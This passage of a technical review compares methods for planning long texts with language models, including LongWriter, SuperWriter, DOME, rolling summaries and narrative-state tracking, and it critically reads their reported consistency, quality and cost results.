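The plan improved length slightly in every band, perhaps because it gives a word count for each part. Quality rose by 5 points on requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words but fell by 2 to 3 points in the other three bands. If plans mainly keep long texts from losing their structure, the longest requests should have gained the most, but their quality fell. However, the two longest bands contain only 31 and 27 requests, so chance could explain both the gain and the loss there.

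Bai and colleagues suggest that the model might have internalised the planning when it learned to write the texts, so it no longer needed to write out a plan. This would explain the similar overall scores, but the scores could also be similar if the model didn't follow its written plan, or if plans improved some texts and harmed others by committing the model to a poor structure.

The training data partly supports the explanation. GPT-4o wrote all of AgentWrite's texts from plans, so even the version that never saw a plan learned to imitate planned texts. The experiment therefore tests whether a model that imitates planned texts also benefits from seeing the plans, rather than comparing planned writing with unplanned writing.

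Still, a model can reproduce the structure of planned texts without an internal plan of the whole. After an introduction and a section on the causes of a war, it can predict a section on the main battles because that usually comes next. It could choose every section this way, one at a time, much as Gemma 2 9B seemed to take up each new topic at the paragraph break.

A direct test would be to look for AgentWrite's plan in LongWriter-9B's activations before it writes the first word. Another test would be to repeat the training with long texts written without a plan. If adding plans helped much more with these texts than with the originals, that would suggest the original model had learned to plan from its training texts. Bai and colleagues ran neither test and offer their explanation only as a possibility.

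### Rewarding a model for thinking before it writes

A year later, a team that included two of LongWriter's researchers got a very different result with reinforcement learning. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, started from Qwen2.5-32B and gave it no example answers to imitate. The training combined three rewards:

- The length reward is highest when the text falls within a range that another model estimates from the request.
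- The writing reward comes from a model based on Qwen2.5-72B, which learned from human choices between pairs of texts.
- The format reward checks that the answer has the required parts, and penalises repetition.

For a text of $n$ words and a range from $a$ to $b$, the length reward is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} n/a & \text{if } n < a \\ 1 & \text{if } a \le n \le b \\ (m-n)/(m-b) & \text{if } n > b \end{cases}$$

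where $m$ is the maximum length. A request for a 3,000-word essay has a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, so an essay of 1,350 words gets 0.5. On its own, this reward would encourage padding. A model could reach the range by writing nearly identical paragraphs, which is why the format reward penalises repetition. Training puts the three rewards on the same scale before averaging them, so none can dominate just because its numbers are larger.

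Wu and colleagues trained one version of a model to answer directly and another to write reasoning text first. They prompted the second version to plan the structure, consider different approaches, question its choices and refine the result. Its writing reward started close to zero because it had to learn how to use the reasoning step, but later exceeded the direct version's.

Wu and colleagues compared the versions with and without reasoning on Arena-Write, a set of 100 requests, 40 of which ask for more than 2,000 words. They had a model judge compare each answer with those of six other models, then converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The version with reasoning reached 1,221 and the direct version 668. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the higher-rated model should win about 96% of the time.

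The reasoning text got longer during training and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues say that beyond a certain point, more reasoning mostly meant drafting whole paragraphs in advance, which added little and used up space that the answer needed.

### Why the two results seem to conflict

Writing a plan first made little difference to LongWriter-9B, but reasoning first made a much larger difference to LongWriter-Zero on Arena-Write, partly because the version of LongWriter-Zero that wrote directly was a weak baseline. Its rating of 668 was about level with that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. When Wu and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning to train the same base model on ordinary writing examples and LongWriter's long texts, it reached 964. The version with reasoning was still 257 points ahead of this fine-tuned model, less than half its lead over the direct version.

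The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on the test. On WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing requests that another model scores out of 10, the version with reasoning scored 8.12 and the direct version 8.04. Arena-Write compares texts in pairs, which can turn a small but consistent advantage into a large Elo gap because a slightly better text can win nearly every time. But the two tests also seem to measure different things, since LongWriter-8B and DeepSeek-V3 scored 7.91 and 7.95 on WritingBench while their Arena-Write ratings were 779 points apart.

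Arena-Write's judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model Wu and colleagues also used to build the writing reward. If the judge and the reward share preferences that human readers don't, Arena-Write would overstate the quality of the version that got more writing reward. Human raters compared the final LongWriter-Zero with two other models and tended to prefer it. But LongWriter-Zero had extra training on books and reports, and the raters didn't compare the versions with and without reasoning.

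Even allowing for these problems, reasoning probably helped LongWriter-Zero more than the plan helped LongWriter-9B. The two experiments differ in at least three relevant ways.

LongWriter-9B learned to imitate plans, whether or not they led to good texts. LongWriter-Zero was rewarded only for the result, so training could favour the kinds of planning that improved the writing. It could also adapt its plans to the request, planning more for a legal report than for a birthday message.

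Second, a model can use reasoning text for more than an outline like AgentWrite's, such as considering the audience or noticing that two sections overlap. In *R2-Write* (2026), training that explicitly taught reflection and revision gave better results on writing tasks than both LongWriter and LongWriter-Zero. This is some evidence that these other uses matter, though the systems differ in other ways too.

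Third, the versions without a plan were trained differently. LongWriter-9B learned from thousands of texts that GPT-4o had written from plans, while the direct version of LongWriter-Zero had no examples and had to learn how to organise a long text from rewards alone. A written plan may help a model more if it hasn't already learned from planned texts.

No experiment has changed these one at a time. Repeating the LongWriter-Zero training with the reasoning text limited to an outline would show how much of the gain came from planning.

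### Learning to plan, draft and revise

SuperWriter (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), one of the methods in Song's comparison, combines supervised examples with preference training. The researchers made the examples by having GPT-4o write texts in three stages. GPT-4o first discussed the request with itself and settled on themes, characters and a paragraph-by-paragraph outline with word counts. It then reasoned briefly before writing each paragraph, with the previous paragraph in view. Finally, it checked every paragraph and revised the ones with problems.

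This took 30 to 40 calls per text. Wu and colleagues recorded the process for 4,000 requests and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each stage separately, so the trained model needs only three calls.

They then trained it to prefer plans that lead to good texts. For each request, the model writes five plans, four drafts from each plan and three revisions of each draft, which makes 60 finished texts. A judge ranks them, and each gets a score $r$ from −2 for the worst sixth to +2 for the best. The value of plan $i$ is the average over its twelve texts:

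$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{k=1}^{3} r_{ijk}$$

Each plan is valued by the texts it leads to, so a plan that looks impressive but leads to dull texts gets a low value. Judging the plan by itself might miss this problem. The model then learns to prefer the best plan to the two worst. Training on drafts and revisions works in a similar way.

WritingBench scores show what each part added.

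| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7.43 |
| Trained only on the finished texts | 8.21 |
| Trained on all three stages | 8.47 |
| With preference training as well | 8.51 |

Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from imitating the finished texts in a single call. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that a model can get most of the benefit of planned texts without writing a plan. The three stages added 0.26 points, but not all of that gain can be credited to planning, since the model also reasoned about each paragraph and revised its draft. Preference training added only 0.04 points.

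However, the model tended to write too much even when the request was short, and its score for meeting length requirements fell from 7.5 before training to 6.3 afterward. Three calls also take longer than one.

### Expanding a plan into a novel

LongWriter and SuperWriter learned from text by GPT-4o. For *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, the company Pageshift Entertainment used novels by human authors instead. It collected about 6,000 public-domain books and had language models summarise each book's scenes, then its chapters, then the whole book, along with its characters, story arcs and style. It also generated a request that each book could have answered.

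Training reverses this order. The model, based on the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, learns to start from the request and write a short preview, a plan for the book, a plan for the first chapter and then the chapter itself. It plans the later chapters and their scenes before writing them, so it writes every level of the hierarchical plan itself.

Planning text makes up 39% of the training tokens and the novels 60%. At that ratio, a 60,000-word novel comes with about 39,000 words of planning. These plans are summaries of finished books, so in training the plan always matches the text, but when the model writes a new book, its plan may not work.

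Pageshift evaluated its own model with seven tests it designed from theories of narrative. Another model picks out features of the first chapter, and a program applies fixed rules to them. One test checks whether a goal from the first four paragraphs still drives the action later. Pageshift's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four, but it came first on only three tests when three open models were included in the comparison.

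These tests cover only first chapters, and mostly just their opening paragraphs, so they provide little evidence about the quality of a whole book. They also can't show that the planning helped, because Pageshift didn't train a version on the same novels without the plans. Any advantage could come from learning from human prose.

Pageshift tested whether the model uses its plan. In 128 generated books, about half of the model's attention while writing a chapter typically went to earlier parts of the text, including the plan, and the rest to the chapter itself. In one first chapter, attention to the plan's rules for the story's world rose sharply when the text turned to political factions and their alliances. Pageshift concludes that the plan remains active throughout the writing.

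Attention to earlier text is weak evidence that a model follows its plan, because a model can attend to text without following it. In later chapters, the earlier text also includes previous chapters as well as the plan. A stronger test would be to change the plan and check whether the story changes with it, as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes.

Pageshift also had a model judge score how well each stage followed the one before it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The percentages below are these scores rescaled so that 1 is 0% and 7 is 100%.

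| Step | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Request to preview | 94% | 86% |
| Preview to book plan | 54% | 28% |
| Book plan to first chapter | 39% | 31% |

The preview followed the request closely, but much of it was missing from the book plan, so a detail can disappear before the model starts writing the story. The last row may look worse than it is, because one chapter can't carry out the plan for a whole book. The first chapter followed its own plan much more closely, but Pageshift considers the later chapters' scores too low for reliable book-length writing.

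The model also couldn't reliably finish very long books. Pageshift had trained it on texts of up to 262,144 tokens, but when it wrote at that length, it eventually began repeating itself and never recovered.

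## Updating the plan and tracking what has been written

An outline can't include details that the model invents later, such as the harbour fire in the earlier example of the two brothers. AgentWrite keeps such details available by giving the model all the text written so far, but the model still has to identify which of several thousand details matter for the next passage.

Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to delay part of the planning until the earlier text has been written, so that the plan can reflect it. The other is to keep a compact record of the text for the model to consult as it writes. Some systems do both.

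### Planning again while writing

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outlining*, treat planning and writing as a single process called recursive planning. Each task is either retrieval (looking something up), reasoning (working something out, such as who committed a murder) or composition (writing text). A large task is split into smaller ones, each with its own type, which can be split again.

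The program keeps all the tasks in a graph that records which ones depend on which. A task is active if it is ready to start, suspended if it is waiting for others, and silent once it is finished. The program then repeats three steps until every task is silent:

1. It picks the active task nearest the top of the graph.
2. If the task is simple enough, the model carries it out. Otherwise the model splits it into subtasks, and the program suspends the original task until they are finished.
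3. The program activates every task that now has all it was waiting for.

Two rules keep the plans usable. A composition task must end with a composition subtask, so that planning always leads to text. A reasoning task must follow each series of retrievals to summarise the results.

For a murder mystery, the model might split the work into choosing the culprit, writing the discovery of the body and writing the investigation. It plans the investigation in detail only after writing the discovery scene. If that scene mentions a locked window, the model can build a chapter around it. However, the published algorithm only adds subtasks and never reopens finished ones. If the investigation makes the chosen culprit impossible, the model can't go back and choose another.

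Xiong and colleagues tested the system on 2,000-word stories with two models from 2024. They mainly compared it with Agents' Room, which completes its plan before it writes. A language model judged the stories in pairs, and a statistical model turned the results into a score for each method. The ratio of two methods' scores gives the odds that the first method's story beats the second's, ignoring ties.

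| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Agents' Room | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Recursive planning | 2.14 | 2.85 |
| Recursive planning, whole plan made in one step | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Recursive planning, no task types | 0.72 | 0.51 |

By these scores, planning in stages beats planning everything at once about two to one with GPT-4o and three to one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is close to a direct test of a developing plan against a fixed one. But planning in stages also means planning more, so the gain might come from the extra planning rather than its timing. Without task types, the system scored below Agents' Room, so splitting tasks recursively isn't enough by itself.

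Recursive planning's lead over Agents' Room grew when Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 4,000 and then 8,000 words. At 2,000 words, more than half of the comparisons were close to even. Agents' Room always divides a story among five writing calls, so an 8,000-word story needs about 1,600 words from each, which is near the most GPT-4o would usually write. Recursive planning can divide a story into more pieces, which may explain some of its growing lead.

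The method also worked for reports on 100 topics. A model judge scored the reports it wrote with GPT-4o 4.79 out of 5 for depth, compared with 4.30 for STORM's reports and 3.74 for reports from the same search system without recursive planning.

### Repairing a plot before writing it

Some faults start in the plan and are easier to fix before any prose depends on them. Plotter, a system by Gu and colleagues, stores the plot as a graph of events, with links showing where one event causes, foreshadows or creates suspense about another. A second graph holds the characters and their relationships. Three model critics check the theme, characters and plot for faults, and an editing step repairs them by adding, removing or reconnecting events.

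A program rejects an edit if the causal links form a loop, since an event can't cause itself, or if any event doesn't connect to both the beginning and the ending. These checks don't depend on a model's judgement, but they cover only how events are connected, so they would miss a contradiction such as a character drowning in the fourth event and giving a speech in the ninth.

In one published example, the hero, Elias, is defeated in scene 7 and fights back in scene 8 with no explanation. The character critic flagged the weak motive, and the editor added an event in which his guilt over missing people from scene 1 turns into resolve. His sudden leadership of a crowd still seemed unearned, so the editor added three more events: he admits his past arrogance, makes up with his partner and finds a way to mobilise the crowd.

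Gu and colleagues compared scripts of about 10,000 words written from 50 premises. On narrative, the judge preferred Plotter's scripts to DOC's for 78% to 92% of the premises, depending on the underlying model. Against Dramatron, another script-writing system, Plotter won 74% with GPT-4.1 but only 48% with DeepSeek-R1. The repairs seem to matter, because the full system beat a version without them more than 80% of the time. Going from three rounds of repair to five added scenes, but it also made the wording more repetitive, and fewer repairs passed the checks.

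Plotter stops updating its graph once the writing starts and relies on a running summary of the earlier scenes, so it can supply a missing motive but can't use the graph to stop scene 20 from contradicting a detail invented in scene 5.

### Storing facts and compressing the history

*Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents DOME, a method that develops its plan as it writes and keeps a record of what it has written. DOME first writes a rough five-part outline, from the opening situation to the resolution. When it reaches each part, it uses the text so far to expand that part into three detailed points.

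After DOME writes each passage, a model turns the sentences into facts with a subject, an action, an object and a chapter number, such as (Mara, lost, left hand, 3). These facts form a knowledge graph. Before writing the next passage, DOME looks up facts about the people and things in the next outline point. A model then scores each fact for relevance, and the highest-scoring ones go into the prompt.

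This depends on the search terms matching the names in the stored facts. For example, the two brothers are due to leave by boat in chapter 12, after the fire in chapter 7. If DOME stored the fact as (fire, destroyed, boats, 7), a search for "boat" should find it, but if it stored only (fire, destroyed, harbour, 7), the search might miss it, and the brothers would sail from a harbour that had already been destroyed.

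When DOME used its record with Qwen1.5-72B, a 2024 model, 0.56% of the stored facts conflicted with others, compared with 4.52% without the record. But the version without the record had access to only the last two rounds of its conversation, so the result mostly shows that a model with almost no memory contradicts itself.

DOME is also slow. Wang and colleagues report about 200 calls and four hours for a 7,000-word story. When Wan and Chen ran it with newer models, it needed about 3,500 calls for 10,000 words and still had a higher error density than a simple rolling summary.

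*StoryWriter* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps its record of what it has written as ordinary text. It plans a list of events, each with a time, a place and characters, and a second model call checks that each event makes sense. It then splits the events into smaller ones and distributes them over the chapters, sometimes out of chronological order. Before writing each small event, it condenses the story so far to what is relevant to that event. Afterwards, it rewrites the new passage if it departs from the plan.

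Using GPT-4o mini, StoryWriter produced stories of about 8,100 words. Human raters gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5, against 3.8 for Agents' Room and 3.7 for DOC, whose stories were less than half as long. When Xia and colleagues removed the compression step, the average score from a model judge fell from 4.3 to 3.9, but the coherence score rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that compression prevents contradictions, though it seems to have helped with qualities such as complexity and surprise.

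### How a rolling summary loses facts

A rolling summary is simpler. After each chapter, the model receives the old summary and the new chapter, and writes a new summary to replace the old one:

$$M_t = \text{LM}(M_{t-1},\ c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is chapter $t$ and $M_t$ is the summary after it. The model sees only $M_t$ and the outline when it writes the next chapter, so the input stays short. But a fact is lost from the summary if any rewriting drops it. If each rewriting had a 97% chance of keeping a minor fact, the chance that it would still be there after 35 rewritings would be $0.97^{35}$, or about 34%. A model is more likely to keep the hero's name than the colour of a door, but a detail that looks minor in chapter 3 may decide the plot in chapter 38.

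Summaries can also change facts without dropping them. One of Wan and Chen's 100,000-word stories is about a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so the characters often check each other's birth dates. In chapter 13, a Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. By chapter 36, the summary gave the year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gave an exact but wrong date, 6 February 1963.

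In another story, a magic stone sang in chapters 2 and 3. Later summaries described it as humming and pulsing, then stated that it had never sung for the hero. Chapter 8 then described the stone as singing for the first time since an event before chapter 2.

In both cases, the facts changed because the model reworded them, not because it lacked space. The summaries had no word limit and were about 4,300 and 2,600 words long.

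### Keeping a narrative state

Wan and Chen's system replaces the summary with a narrative state, a structured record that the model updates entry by entry. It has three parts:

- Character entries give each character's current location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- Past events are things that have happened, aren't already in the outline and might affect later chapters.
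- Future requirements are promises the story has yet to keep, such as an unanswered question or a planted clue.

The model first writes an outline with a description and target length for each chapter, and this outline never changes. It then goes through the same steps for every chapter:

1. The program gives it the user's request, the full outline, the current state and the task for this chapter, but none of the earlier text.
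2. The model can open up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches, each of which returns the eight best-matching short passages.
3. It writes the chapter, and redrafts it if the program rejects the length.
4. It can correct up to three passages, in this chapter or earlier ones, to fix factual errors but not to polish the style.
5. It submits one update to the state.

The update contains new or replacement character entries $\Delta^C$, new events $\Delta^P$, new requirements $\Delta^{F+}$ and the requirements that the chapter has fulfilled, $\Delta^{F-}$. The program applies them as follows:

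$$C_t = C_{t-1} \triangleleft \Delta^C, \qquad P_t = P_{t-1} \cup \Delta^P, \qquad F_t = (F_{t-1} \cup \Delta^{F+}) \setminus \Delta^{F-}$$

The symbol $\triangleleft$ means that a new entry replaces any old one for the same character. Events are added but never removed, while requirements are removed from the list once the story has met them.

In the story of the two brothers, Tomas and Emil, the update after the harbour fire in chapter 7 might look like this:

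| Part of the state | Before chapter 7 | After chapter 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas | At the harbour inn. Wants passage north. Carries his father's watch. | At the church. Wants passage north. Right hand burned. Has given the watch to Emil. Knows that Emil wrote the letter. |
| Past events | `debt_sold`: the innkeeper sold the brothers' debt to a stranger. | `debt_sold`, unchanged. `harbour_fire`: a fire destroyed the harbour and every boat in it. |
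| Future requirements | `letter_author`: reveal who wrote the letter. | `hidden_boat`: a fisherman mentioned a boat hidden upriver, which a later chapter must use. |

The update leaves the entry about the debt unchanged, whereas a rolling summary would have rewritten it. When the model reaches chapter 12, the outline still has the brothers leave by boat. But the model's input now shows that the boats in the harbour have burned and another lies upriver, so the chapter can follow the outline without contradicting the fire.

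Character entries share some of a summary's weakness, because the model rewrites the whole entry whenever a character changes. If the next entry for Tomas leaves out his burned hand, the state no longer includes it. But an update only rewrites the entries of the characters it includes.

A state can also preserve a mistake. In one 10,000-word horror story, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in chapter 4. The model recorded the new name, and every later chapter that mentioned him used it. The version written with a rolling summary never changed the bishop's name. No step in the system checks a new entry against earlier chapters, and the models rarely used the correction tool, at most 2.3 times per story on average.

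Training might make the updates more reliable. Wan and Chen used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with half of the reward depending on how accurately it updated the state. The model's error density at 10,000 words fell from 15.6 to 12.1. They tested this on only 20 prompts, which they had also used to compare versions of the model during training.

### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

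Wan and Chen compared the narrative state with a rolling summary at four lengths. For each prompt, both versions used the same frozen outline and the same backbone. They used 100 prompts at the first three lengths and 50 at 100,000 words. The table gives error densities, counted over roughly the last 10,000 words of each story.

| Backbone | Record | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
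| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rolling summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Narrative state | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rolling summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Narrative state | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.69 | 7.22 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the narrative state led to fewer contradictions than an ordinary summary at every length. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods were about equal at 10,000 words, and the state was better from 20,000 words on. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can keep track of a 10,000-word story with an ordinary summary. All the differences were statistically significant except Luna's at 10,000 words. However, the state's advantage with Luna at 100,000 words is not significant if we count the types of error in each story instead of every contradiction.

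The biggest improvements were in exact facts. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 100,000-word stories, the state cut conflicts in characters' appearance from 1.32 to 0.65 per 10,000 words, and confused names from 0.75 to 0.19.

Judged writing quality barely changed with length. Scores stayed between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 with the rolling summary and between 9.0 and 9.3 with the narrative state. The narrative state scored at most about a quarter of a point higher.

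In the table, most of the rolling summaries' increase in density comes between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Some of that is due to the measurement, because only the 10,000-word window includes the opening chapters. Abandoned plot threads also inflate the figures for longer stories. Without them, the rolling summary's density hardly changed between 20,000 and 100,000 words, going from 10.2 to 10.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 7.8 to 7.4 for Luna. Over the same range, the narrative state's density fell from 7.8 to 6.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 6.6 to 5.3 for Luna. The state's advantage therefore grew mainly because its own results improved.

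### The state and the earlier text

Both versions had the same outline, so the difference between them must come from what the model could find out about the text it had already written. The state may not be the only cause, because the version that used it could also open and search earlier chapters, while the version with a rolling summary couldn't.

Wan and Chen separated these two sources of information in 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

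| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Error types per 10,000 words | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative state and access to earlier chapters | 8.35 | 5.38 | 9.14 |
| Access to earlier chapters only | 9.40 | 5.90 | 9.05 |
| Narrative state only | 9.79 | 6.58 | 8.98 |
| Rolling summary | 10.92 | 6.76 | 8.99 |

Removing either the state or access to earlier chapters made the stories significantly less consistent. Without the state, the model read and searched earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31, but still made more errors in the timeline and plot and left more threads unfinished. Without access to earlier chapters, it made more errors in factual details and dates.

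Wan and Chen conclude that the benefit comes mainly from tracking the state. This table doesn't support that very well. Tracking the state without access to earlier chapters was only slightly better than the rolling summary on error types and no better on writing quality. Access to earlier chapters without any state did better than either. Their argument is stronger for Luna, which almost never searched and still benefited from the full system at longer lengths. But even Luna opened earlier chapters about 28 times per 100,000-word story.

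The amount of information may matter as well as its structure. The final state for a 110,700-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 18,500 words long, while the summary that lost Dr Vale's birth date, late in a 100,000-word story by Luna, had fewer than 4,300 words. These are single examples from different models, but a record four times as long can hold many more details. Wan and Chen didn't test the rolling-summary version with the same access to earlier chapters. Doing so would help to show how much the structure itself contributes.

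*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate evidence that a structured state helps. Its system, Magnet, stores the story's facts as named values and overwrites them when they change. For example, when a character reveals a letter she has been hiding, "holding back evidence" changes from true to false. In stories of 10,000 to 15,000 words, removing the state raised the average number of faults noted by two model judges from 84 to 117. This test used only five stories, and the faults included awkward sentences and weak chapter endings as well as inconsistencies.

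### What the record costs

The cost of Wan and Chen's system grows roughly in line with story length. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a story cost $0.17 at 10,000 words and $1.32 at 100,000, almost the same as with a rolling summary ($0.19 and $1.39). The rolling summary costs more in output because the model keeps rewriting it. The narrative state costs more in input because the program resends it with every call, but the provider caches about 60% of that input and charges much less for it. Without the cache, the 100,000-word story would cost $2.28.

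The near-linear growth in total input may not continue for much longer texts. The list of past events gains about four entries per chapter and never gets shorter, so each chapter requires more input than the last. Average input per chapter rose from about 71,000 tokens in the shortest stories to 187,000 in the longest. The total stayed nearly proportional to length partly because chapters in the longest stories were 2.5 times as long, so there were only four times as many. A 100,000-word novel in 1,000-word chapters would probably need more input than this trend predicts.

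### How far the results extend

Wan and Chen tested only stories, and all their scores come from a model judge. In a factual report, a state could keep a wrong date consistent throughout, so the writer would still need to check it against the sources.

These results also don't show how planned writing compares with direct generation in long texts, because Wan and Chen tested direct generation only at 10,000 words. Ho and colleagues did include a single-model baseline for stories of 50,000 to 60,000 words, using Claude Opus 4.7, which also writes Magnet's prose. The judges noted 201 faults per story for the single model and 86 for Magnet. But when they scored each story as a whole, the single model got 81.5 out of 100 and Magnet 80.0, which is too close to separate the two with five stories per method. Magnet's advantage came from the scores for individual chapters and sentences.

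## Planned and direct writing compared

Most systems that plan before writing have a published result in which they beat direct generation. Many of these comparisons change other things besides the plan, so the plan may not have caused the improvement. A fair test has to meet four conditions.

A fair comparison of planned and direct writing must use the same model for both. ConStory-Bench doesn't meet this condition, because its planned systems ran on different models from the direct ones. The finished texts must also be about equally long, since a longer text can cover more of its subject but can also contain more mistakes. AgentWrite's small gain in quality over GPT-4o is hard to interpret for this second reason.

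The two methods should also use similar amounts of computation. If one planned story takes as much computation as eight direct ones, it should be compared with the best of those eight. Finally, the judge shouldn't be the model that wrote the texts.

Even a fair test can only show what a separate planning step adds. It can't compare planning with no planning at all, because current models can plan in their reasoning text.

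### Five methods at 10,000 words

Wan and Chen come closest to meeting these conditions. They had two models write 10,000-word stories by direct generation and by four planned methods. All the methods used the same 100 prompts except DOME, a planned method that used 20. Two of the other planned methods write chapter by chapter from the same fixed outline, one with a rolling summary and the other with a narrative state. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote none of the stories.

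| Backbone | Method | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Error types per 10,000 words | Writing quality (out of 10) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Direct generation | 9.29 | 6.23 | 8.71 | 9,416 |
| | DOME | 16.77 | 9.61 | 4.87 | 9,990 |
| | StoryWriter | 11.80 | 7.40 | 7.35 | 9,830 |
| | Outline and rolling summary | 9.17 | 5.98 | 8.95 | 10,186 |
| | Outline and narrative state | 6.39 | 4.54 | 9.00 | 11,365 |
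| GPT-5.6 Luna | Direct generation | 7.96 | 5.43 | 9.23 | 9,721 |
| | DOME | 11.42 | 6.86 | 6.95 | 10,080 |
| | StoryWriter | 7.68 | 5.16 | 8.41 | 10,304 |
| | Outline and rolling summary | 6.65 | 4.64 | 9.23 | 10,909 |
| | Outline and narrative state | 6.83 | 4.85 | 9.26 | 11,155 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an outline and a rolling summary made almost no difference to consistency (9.17 against 9.29). With GPT-5.6 Luna, they lowered the density from 7.96 to 6.65 and left quality unchanged. Wan and Chen treat differences below about 0.7 as noise, so the reduction with Luna is probably real, though they report no significance test for it. They did test the narrative state against direct generation, and it had significantly fewer contradictions with both models.

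The stories differ slightly in length, however, and this matters most for Luna, whose direct stories were 11% shorter than its rolling-summary stories. Multiplying each method's contradiction density by its average story length gives roughly 7.7 contradictions per direct story, 7.3 with the rolling summary and 7.6 with the narrative state. So Luna made about the same number of contradictions per story with each method, and its planned stories look better because they are longer.

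Judges report fewer errors per word in longer texts, so dividing error counts by length may favor the longer stories. Wan and Chen corrected for a gap of the same size at 20,000 words, but not at 10,000, where the judge checks whole stories. The narrative state's advantage with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is better supported, because those stories had fewer contradictions in total (about 7.3 against 8.8) despite being longer.

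The types of error also differ. Luna's rolling-summary stories had fewer conflicting numbers than its direct ones (0.99 against 1.55 per 10,000 words) and fewer conflicting durations (0.53 against 0.89). But they had more inconsistencies in characters' appearance (0.93 against 0.57), more abrupt changes of style and slightly more abandoned plot threads. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did worse on all three with the rolling summary. In a single call, the sentence that gave a character green eyes stays in the model's context, but a summary may omit it.

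DOME did worse than direct generation on both measures with both backbones. StoryWriter's writing was also worse with both, and its slight advantage in consistency with Luna is within the noise. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge reported 0.25 abrupt changes of style per 10,000 words in directly generated stories, 1.05 in StoryWriter's and 1.67 in DOME's. Both systems build a story from many small pieces without showing the model all the earlier text, which may explain why the pieces don't match. Wan and Chen had to adapt both systems, so these scores may understate the systems' performance.

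The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the outline, because the successful planned methods also wrote in chapters, carried a record forward and did far more reasoning. Giving the same outline to a model that writes the story in one call would have separated the outline's effect from the effects of these other differences.

### What planning costs, and what happens to failed attempts

These are the average costs per 10,000-word story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, measured on five prompts.

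| Method | Calls | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 2 | 32,500 | $0.02 |
| StoryWriter | 26 | 91,200 | $0.07 |
| Outline and narrative state | 68 | 159,100 | $0.17 |
| Outline and rolling summary | 40 | 252,200 | $0.19 |
| DOME | 3,501 | 580,400 | $0.76 |

The two best planning methods produced eight or nine times as many tokens as direct generation. A 10,000-word story has about 13,000 tokens, so the rolling-summary method produced about nineteen tokens for every one in the finished story, compared with fewer than three for direct generation. The rest of the rolling-summary method's tokens went into reasoning, summaries and rejected drafts.

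Wan and Chen didn't spend the price difference on improving the direct stories. For the price of one planned story, a user could generate several direct ones and have a model pick the best, or generate one and have it corrected several times. Either might remove planning's small quality advantage with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Seventeen cents is very little for a story that someone intends to read, so the cost matters more for a fair comparison than it does to most users.

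The judge scored only stories within 20% of the target length, which probably favors direct generation. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts and some of Luna's fell outside that range. If the rejected attempts were also worse in other ways, such as by rushing the ending, the table makes direct generation look better than it is. DOME and StoryWriter also had to get the whole story within that range, whereas the two methods that write chapter by chapter only had to replace any chapter that missed its own target.

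The table therefore compares finished stories of an acceptable length. A single request to DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually produces a story of the wrong length, and none of the scores reflect that.

### The plan or the pieces

Most planned systems both write a plan first and split the writing across several calls. *Agents' Room* (2024) tested the two separately, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. The model wrote stories with and without a plan, and with one writing call or five. The plan covers the conflict, characters, setting and plot. The five calls write the exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and resolution. Repetition here is the share of three-word sequences that recur, either within one story or between stories written from different prompts.

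| Version | Average words | Repetition within stories | Repetition between stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 1,207 | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| Plan, one writing call | 926 | 29.7% | 33.5% |
| No plan, five writing calls | 3,278 | 47.5% | 44.1% |
| Plan, five writing calls | 3,034 | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| Human writers | 1,439 | 15.5% | 19.2% |

The extra length came entirely from the additional writing calls. Adding a plan made the stories slightly shorter, whether the model wrote them in one call or five. Human writers produced about 1,400 words from the same prompts, so the five-call versions were much too long. Splitting a text across calls makes it longer, but reaching the right length requires a word count or a budget for each part.

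Planning inside a single prompt doesn't seem to help models meet a target length for stories either. *Plan-and-Write: Structure-Guided Length Control for LLMs without Model Retraining* (2025), which is unrelated to the 2019 system called Plan-and-Write, asks models to plan and count words before they answer. This helped with summaries, but for stories, five of six models came closer to the target length with an ordinary prompt. Planning raised one model's average error from 20% to 84%.

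### Adding checks to the plan

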